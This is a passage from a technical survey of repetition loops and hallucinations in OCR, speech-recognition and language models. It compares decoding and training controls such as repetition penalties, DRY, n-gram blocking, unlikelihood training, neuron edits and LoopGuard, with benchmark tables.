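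Cardoso and colleagues used a related method, direct preference optimization, which needs no sampling during training. It takes pairs of existing transcripts of the same page and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Four models transcribed each page, and a large vision-language model scored their transcripts along with the reference. When the researchers selected 49,170 pairs, they kept looping transcripts as the worse member wherever possible. The table gives the percentage of looping pages:

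| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.40 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60 | 3.23 | 1.41 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.96 | 16.13 | 4.03 |

Preference training reduced loops in all five models. Each looping page adds 0.2 points to the loop rate, so the two best results correspond to one and two looping pages. The original Qwen2.5-VL-3B rarely looped, but it also read pages poorly, with a quality score of 0.549 that rose to 0.819 with fine-tuning. A low loop rate therefore doesn't show that a model uses its source well.

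### Silence and repetition in Whisper

Whisper's decoder can't write a token for silence, so it has to end the text immediately when a recording contains no speech, and it often doesn't. Zolkepli ran three of OpenAI's versions (large-v2, large-v3 and turbo) on 1,810 clips of silence, music and other sounds, and every version wrote something for every clip.

Published hallucination rates for Whisper vary widely. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), which used more than 300,000 recordings without speech, large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of its inputs. The output was often repeated acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026)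 reports rates of 86.8% for large-v3 and 72.6% for the much smaller Whisper small, so a larger model does not necessarily hallucinate less.

All of these rates include output other than loops. The 100% and 40.3% rates include any text, while the 86.8% and 72.6% rates depend on thresholds for the text's average log probability and the network's estimated probability that there is no speech. The 2025 study removed repeated fragments before analysing the invented phrases, so its catalogue doesn't show how common loops were.

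Whisper's standard check for silence may also miss loops. It discards a segment if the network gives a probability above 0.6 that there is no speech and the average log probability of the text is below -1.0. But the model usually assigns looped text a high probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the average log probability is -0.11, so the check keeps the text and the separate compression test has to catch the loop.

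Loops on real speech are a different problem from text written for non-speech sounds, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. Zolkepli also tested two versions of Whisper further trained on Malay. They wrote text for only 77.8% and 9.4% of the 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 100% for OpenAI's versions. But on the clips where a unit occurs a known number of times, their 95th percentile of written copies per true copy was 55.0 and 73.3, compared with 18.3 for turbo, even though those clips contain everything the model needs to produce the right transcript.

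In long recordings, a loop can also spread from one stretch of audio to the next. Whisper transcribes 30 seconds at a time and can pass the text of one window to the decoder as context for the next. If a window ends in a loop, self-reinforcement can therefore continue into the next window even though the audio has changed. OpenAI's decoding procedure limits this by not passing on text produced at a temperature above 0.5. Users can also stop Whisper from passing text between windows, though the transcript is then less consistent from one window to the next. Many production systems run Whisper without its original decoding procedure and so lack these safeguards.

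Pauses also make invented text more likely. A 2024 study summarized in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts* found unsupported content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, with higher rates for recordings with long pauses. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) looks for the cause of invented text in the decoder's self-attention by disabling one head at a time and measuring how often Whisper large-v3 still writes text for city noises.

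### Attention to the source during a loop

If neglect of the page caused loops in document reading, attention to the image should fall when a loop begins. The closest measurement comes from video. *VideoSTF* (2026) measured the share of attention that a 7-billion-parameter video model gave to the video tokens while describing a clip, averaged over all heads and layers. In outputs that repeated themselves, the share fell from 19.3% in the first 50 tokens to 9.6% in the last 50, about the same as in normal outputs, where it fell from 19.0% to 9.5%. Measured from the start of the repetition, the share fell from 15.4% to 10.0%, less than it fell in normal outputs over the same number of tokens.

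The model therefore attended to the video about as much during loops as it otherwise would. The paper instead links the growth of repetition to disrupted information in the encoder about the order of neighbouring frames. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues similarly found that translation models use the source during hallucinations, but in a static way. The total share of attention on the video can't reveal a static pattern, because it stays the same whether attention moves through the video or remains on one frame.

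*LoopGuard* (2026) found a different pattern in text-only models given prompts designed to cause loops. In the heads it examined, attention concentrates on a short repeated stretch at the end of the output. The prompts contain no image or recording that could draw attention away from the repeated text.

An average over all heads could also hide a change in the few that read the page. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) located these heads in document-reading models by matching each correctly transcribed token to its place on the page and crediting a head whenever its strongest attention fell there. In one version of Qwen2-VL, 20 of the 336 heads received 69% of the credit for running text. Disabling the corresponding heads for tables in GLM-OCR lowered its table score by 0.903 on a scale from 0 to 1, while disabling the same number of other heads lowered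 it by 0.032.

The researchers then used prompts without images to identify the heads that copy from earlier text. Of the 20 best heads for copying text and the 20 best for reading page images, 13 to 17 were the same. Disabling the 20 best text-copying heads raised Qwen2-VL's error on page images from 0.11 to 0.62, so the model reads a page largely with heads that can also copy from text.

This suggests one way a loop could start on a legible page. The same heads can take their next token from the image or from the transcript, and a phrase already in the transcript may match their search as well as the right place on the page does. If they switch to the transcript, the model copies its own output using the mechanism it was using to read the page.

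Huangfu and colleagues did not test this idea. They excluded outputs that reached the length limit and scored only correct tokens, which leaves out most loops. But their scoring compares every position a head can attend to, including the text so far, so the same method could show whether the reading heads shift their attention away from the image just before a loop begins.

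## Controls on the generated text

A loop continues because the model copies its own earlier text. The simplest remedies act on that text without using the source. They work with almost any model, and most need no training, so coverage models and source grounding are worth the effort only if they work better.

| Control | What it reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram blocking | The output so far | Forbids any token that would complete a repeated n-gram |
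| Repetition penalty | Which tokens have already appeared | Lowers the scores of those tokens |
| DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") | How far the latest text matches an earlier passage | Lowers the score of the token that would extend the match |
| Unlikelihood training | Earlier words in the training text | The network's weights, through the training loss |
| Neuron edits | Nothing during generation | The weights of selected neurons, once |
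| LoopGuard | The most recent output and the model's confidence | Deletes stored attention data, including the repeated text |

### Blocking and penalizing tokens

N-gram blocking finds earlier occurrences of the last $n-1$ tokens in the output and forbids every token that followed them. A trigram block, for example, lets a decoder write "in the past" only once. Blocking ends any verbatim loop, because a loop must repeat some n-gram, but a trigram block also prevents the decoder from repeating a three-word name. In Liu and colleagues' summarizer, blocking removed all repeated text but produced less readable summaries than their attention filter did.

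The repetition penalty acts on single tokens. Before the softmax, each token has a raw score $z$, called a logit. The penalty replaces the logit of every token that has already appeared with

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z \cdot \theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\theta = 1$ changes nothing and larger values penalize more.

In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) measured a flaw in the formula. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change any probability, so the position of zero is arbitrary, yet the penalty depends on it. Suppose the correct token has already appeared and has a logit of 10, while its strongest rival is new and has a logit of 8. With $\theta = 1.3$, the correct token drops to 7.7 and loses. If we first subtract 7 from every logit, the scores are 3 and 1 and the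 probabilities before the penalty are the same, but the correct token drops only to 2.3 and wins.

Hollows ran five models with a repetition penalty of $\theta = 1.3$, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. The two runs differed in 58% to 96% of their greedy tokens, so a given value of $\theta$ has a different strength in each model. The presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has already appeared, gave identical output in both runs.

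Strong penalties also damage text that has to reuse symbols, such as the data format JSON, which repeats brackets, commas and quotation marks throughout. On 200 JSON tasks, the share of valid outputs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 97% without a penalty to 95.5% at $\theta = 1.1$ and 23% at 1.3. Applying the penalty to log probabilities instead of logits brought the share at 1.3 back to 97% but suppressed repetition less. On four of seven models, no setting of this version suppressed repetition as well as the ordinary penalty did at 1.15 or above.

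*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports similar side effects in Google's Gemma 4 models. A penalty of at least 1.15 reduced loops in several cases. On prompts that often caused loops, a penalty of 1.15 cut endless outputs from 34 to 19 of 48 for the 26-billion-parameter model, but only from 32 to 30 for the 31-billion one. At 1.30, the much smaller E4B model began to corrupt ordinary phrases, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". When asked for a long Rust program, it ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts, mostly with broken code. In one attempt, it replaced `writeln!`, which it had already used correctly, with the nonexistent `writable!`. The 31-billion model had no trouble writing the program at the same setting.

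### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues moved the penalty into training. For each word $x_t$ of the training text, the model minimizes

$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss. The set $C_t$ contains the words that appeared earlier in the text, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, an earlier word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01. $C_t$ leaves out the correct next word, so the loss doesn't penalize repetition that the training text contains. A stronger version also has the model write continuations during training and lowers the probability of words in repeated n-grams.

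Unlike the penalty training of Xu and colleagues, this loss doesn't depend on how probable the word was in an earlier copy. In Nair and Singh's summarizer, it reduced repetition far more than a coverage loss did, although the coverage loss didn't track the source.

### DRY

DRY penalizes a token only if it would extend a passage that the model is already repeating. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe the method, which several popular programs for running open models include. At each step, DRY finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs earlier. If the match is $n$ tokens long, it subtracts

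$$\lambda\, b^{\,n-a} \quad \text{for } n \ge a$$

from the logit of the token that came next the first time. With the usual settings of $\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$ and $a = 2$, a match of three tokens costs 1.4 and a match of six costs 7.5. A penalty of 7.5 divides the token's odds against an unpenalized rival by about 1,800.

DRY's matches can't cross a "sequence breaker", which by default is a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. This protects lists, tables and dialogue. When Weidmann and colleagues removed the breakers, DRY penalized a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps, up from 1.2%.

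They compared DRY with other controls on Llama-3-70B. The repetition column gives the share of steps at which the new token extended a match of at least four tokens. The others give scores on a conversation test and accuracy on knowledge questions and school mathematics:

| Control | Repetition (%) | Conversation (of 10) | Knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 8.95 | 79.2 | 92.1 |
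| Repetition penalty | 6.5 | 8.61 | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| N-gram blocking | 3.5 | 8.12 | 71.4 | 81.2 |
| DRY | 4.2 | 8.97 | 79.1 | 92.0 |

DRY halved repetition here with almost no drop in scores, while n-gram blocking lowered the mathematics score by 11 points. The repetition column also counts harmless reuse of phrases, so it doesn't measure how often the text gets stuck in a loop.

Chen and Wang found that DRY is much more harmful on smaller models. On the same mathematics test, it lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 91.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 83.4% to 78.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a harder test, Qwen's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 68.8% and Llama's from 50.2% to 38.8%. Solutions to mathematics problems constantly reuse expressions, and DRY starts penalizing a match after two or three tokens. In one solution, Qwen correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ and then gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its answer.

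### When a loop becomes inescapable

Chen and Wang mainly asked when a model can still leave a loop that has already begun. Suppose the repeated phrase has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.99. If the decoder samples from all tokens, the probability of completing another copy is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, and the probability of completing 50 more is under 1%, so the loop almost certainly ends.

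In nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$, the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, so the decoder picks it every time. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position in the phrase stays locked, the loop can't end.

A penalty that subtracts $d$ from the logit of the loop's next token, whose probability is $q$, leaves the position locked whenever

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \;\ge\; \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

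With $p = 0.9$, a penalty of 1 raises the probability at which a lock is guaranteed from 0.9 to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945. Self-reinforcement often pushes the probability above these levels, so a penalty with a fixed maximum may not be enough to prevent a lock.

To test this, they repeated 150 passages up to 200 times in each of eleven open models and checked whether the last ten copies were locked. Nucleus sampling alone left 71% to 100% of passages locked, depending on the model. Adding a presence penalty of 1 still left at least 77% locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty, which grows with the number of times a token has appeared, left no passage locked when it counted tokens over the whole text. But it also discourages useful words. With a frequency penalty of only 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43% of the requested items in structured tasks, down from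 66%.

DRY's penalty grows quickly with the length of the repeated match, but breakers limit that length. If a looping JSON record never has more than six tokens between breakers, the longest match is five tokens and the penalty never exceeds 4.3, however many copies the model writes. Chen and Wang measured this effect by inserting a colon into repeated sentences at regular intervals. Of the passages that were locked without DRY, 61% stayed locked with DRY on when a colon followed every six tokens, and 0.2% when a colon followed every eight. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that occurred despite DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers.

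Their remedy is to count copies as well. If the last 24 tokens have occurred before and the same token followed each time, every further occurrence triples the penalty, with no exception for breakers. They tested it on 1,800 structured outputs from five models with up to nine billion parameters:

| Control | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 348 | 319 |
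| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY and the count | 34 | 0 |
| The count alone | 92 | 1 |

Using the count alone also kept mathematics accuracy within about a point of that of the unpenalized models. This is the hardest result for coverage and grounding to match, because a rule that uses only past text ended nearly every loop without retraining.

DRY interferes with repetition that the user wants. On prompts that asked for exact copies of a sentence, paragraph or refrain, the two models tested succeeded more than 90% of the time without a penalty and about 10% of the time with DRY, with or without the count.

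### Changing the network or its stored attention

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes an attempt to remove the tendency to loop by editing the network itself. The researchers asked Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations, and recorded outputs that looped. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the loop's next token, then switched off, reversed or amplified the most promising neurons and tested the edited model on complete outputs. In the 26-billion-parameter model, they instead switched off "experts", subnetworks that the model uses for only some tokens.

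They chose the edits on one set of prompts and then tested them on new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, with 96 outputs per model:

| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Outputs with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 → 3 |

The single-neuron edit named in the paper's title did worse. It removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to select it, but in the new test of E2B it only reduced loops from 6 to 4, and fewer outputs ended naturally. The two-neuron edit also lowered E2B's coverage of the requested list items from 79.5% to 69.5%. In the 26B model, switching off random experts worked about as well.

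With longer length limits, the edited 26B and 31B models wrote fewer verbatim loops but kept correcting themselves without reaching an answer. Outputs that never ended rose from 34 to 39 of 48 for the 26B model and from 32 to 38 for the 31B model. Suppressing repetition can't supply an episode title that the model never learned.

*LoopGuard* intervenes during generation. A transformer normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a loop, the store fills up with copies of the same phrase. LoopGuard monitors the last 256 tokens for three signs of a loop: few distinct tokens, text that compresses very well, and a long run of tokens that the model gives a probability above 0.9. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it rebuilds the store from the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text, and recent tokens outside the repeated passage.

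In tests using greedy decoding on long prompts designed to cause loops, LoopGuard reduced the loop rate on a data extraction task from 100% to 1.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and to 1.7% for Llama3.2-1B. On a recursive writing task, it reduced the rate from about 94% to under 3% for both models. On ordinary questions about long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6, slightly higher than the 50.5 for an unmodified store.

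The loop rates probably overstate LoopGuard's benefit. A run counted as a loop only if it had few distinct tokens, compressed well and came within 20 tokens of the length limit, and LoopGuard acts directly on the first two signs. The paper gives no accuracy for the extraction task. Discarding most of the older text could also harm translation or transcription, where that text includes the source.

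### Repetition that the source requires

None of these controls uses the source to decide whether a repetition is correct. For example, one training pair from Raunak and colleagues is "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". If each word and comma is one token, a trigram block forbids the third "gobble", because the sequence "gobble", comma, "gobble" has already occurred.

DRY is gentler, subtracting 0.8 from the logit of the third "gobble" and 2.45 from that of the fourth. If the model gave the fourth "gobble" a probability of 0.95 and no other candidate had a penalty, its probability after the penalty would be 0.62, and greedy decoding would still choose it. A fifth "gobble", which would be wrong, gets a penalty of 7.5. But these penalties would be the same whether the German sentence contained two copies or twenty.

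A coverage record can make the distinction because each "mjam" has its own source position. Suppose that, at each step, the decoder gives 0.85 of its attention to the word it is translating and 0.05 to each of the others. For simplicity, we leave out the commas:

| | First "mjam" | Second | Third | Fourth | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total attention before the fourth "gobble" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | |
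| Attention while writing the fourth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Total attention before a fifth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Attention while writing a fifth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The fourth copy can come from an unused source word, so its coverage loss is low. A fifth copy would have to reuse a source word, which would make its loss the highest possible.

This assumes that the attention can focus on each of four identical words separately. If it spreads evenly over them, each word receives 0.25 per step and the totals reach 1 after exactly four copies, so a coverage vector would still give the correct count. But the coverage loss would be at its maximum from the second copy on and would penalize the correct output.

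Human translations don't always repeat a phrase as many times as the source does, either. In another of Raunak and colleagues' training pairs, the German for "move! no!" appears three times, but the English only twice. A coverage model would favour a third English copy, which is more faithful to the German but matches the human translation less well.

The same problem is common in documents. If a column of a scanned table contains "0.00" in six consecutive rows, an n-gram block would forbid some of these cells. DRY's penalty stays small if the transcript puts each row on a new line, but grows with every row in an HTML table written on a single line. A coverage record has a separate entry for each cell's place on the page, so it can show that the next "0.00" is correct and when the column ends. Zhao and Gao's formula recognizer is the closest test of this idea, since formulas also repeat symbols,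 but they did not test tables.

Controls on past text can work against source grounding. In a decoder-only model, they often examine the prompt too, which contains the source, so a penalty on repeated sequences discourages the model from copying a name or quotation that it should copy. In ten of Chen and Wang's tasks, every record of a table had to contain the same long note from the prompt. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.8% and 24.8% without a penalty, and both scored zero with the DRY penalty. Some outputs had extra spaces in later copies of the note, which broke the match and avoided the penalty.

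### Prompts with no source to track

In open-ended writing, by contrast, no part of the prompt corresponds to the next sentence. When GPT-2 continued the story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university, a coverage vector could have added up the attention to the prompt's words, but the totals wouldn't have shown how much of the story remained or whether the name should appear again. N-gram blocking, DRY or a count of copies can stop such a loop because the repetition is visible in the output.

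Repetition is harder to prevent in the list of constellations. In one output, Gemma 4 E2B listed the first 47 mostly correctly and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. The prompt asks for 88 names but doesn't contain them, so a coverage record of the prompt can't identify the missing ones. DRY would apply only a weak penalty, because each entry starts on a new line with a different number, so the matches are short. A stricter rule could forbid "Volans" after its first use, but the model would still need 40 other names and might invent them, as the models in Ivgi and colleagues' tests did.
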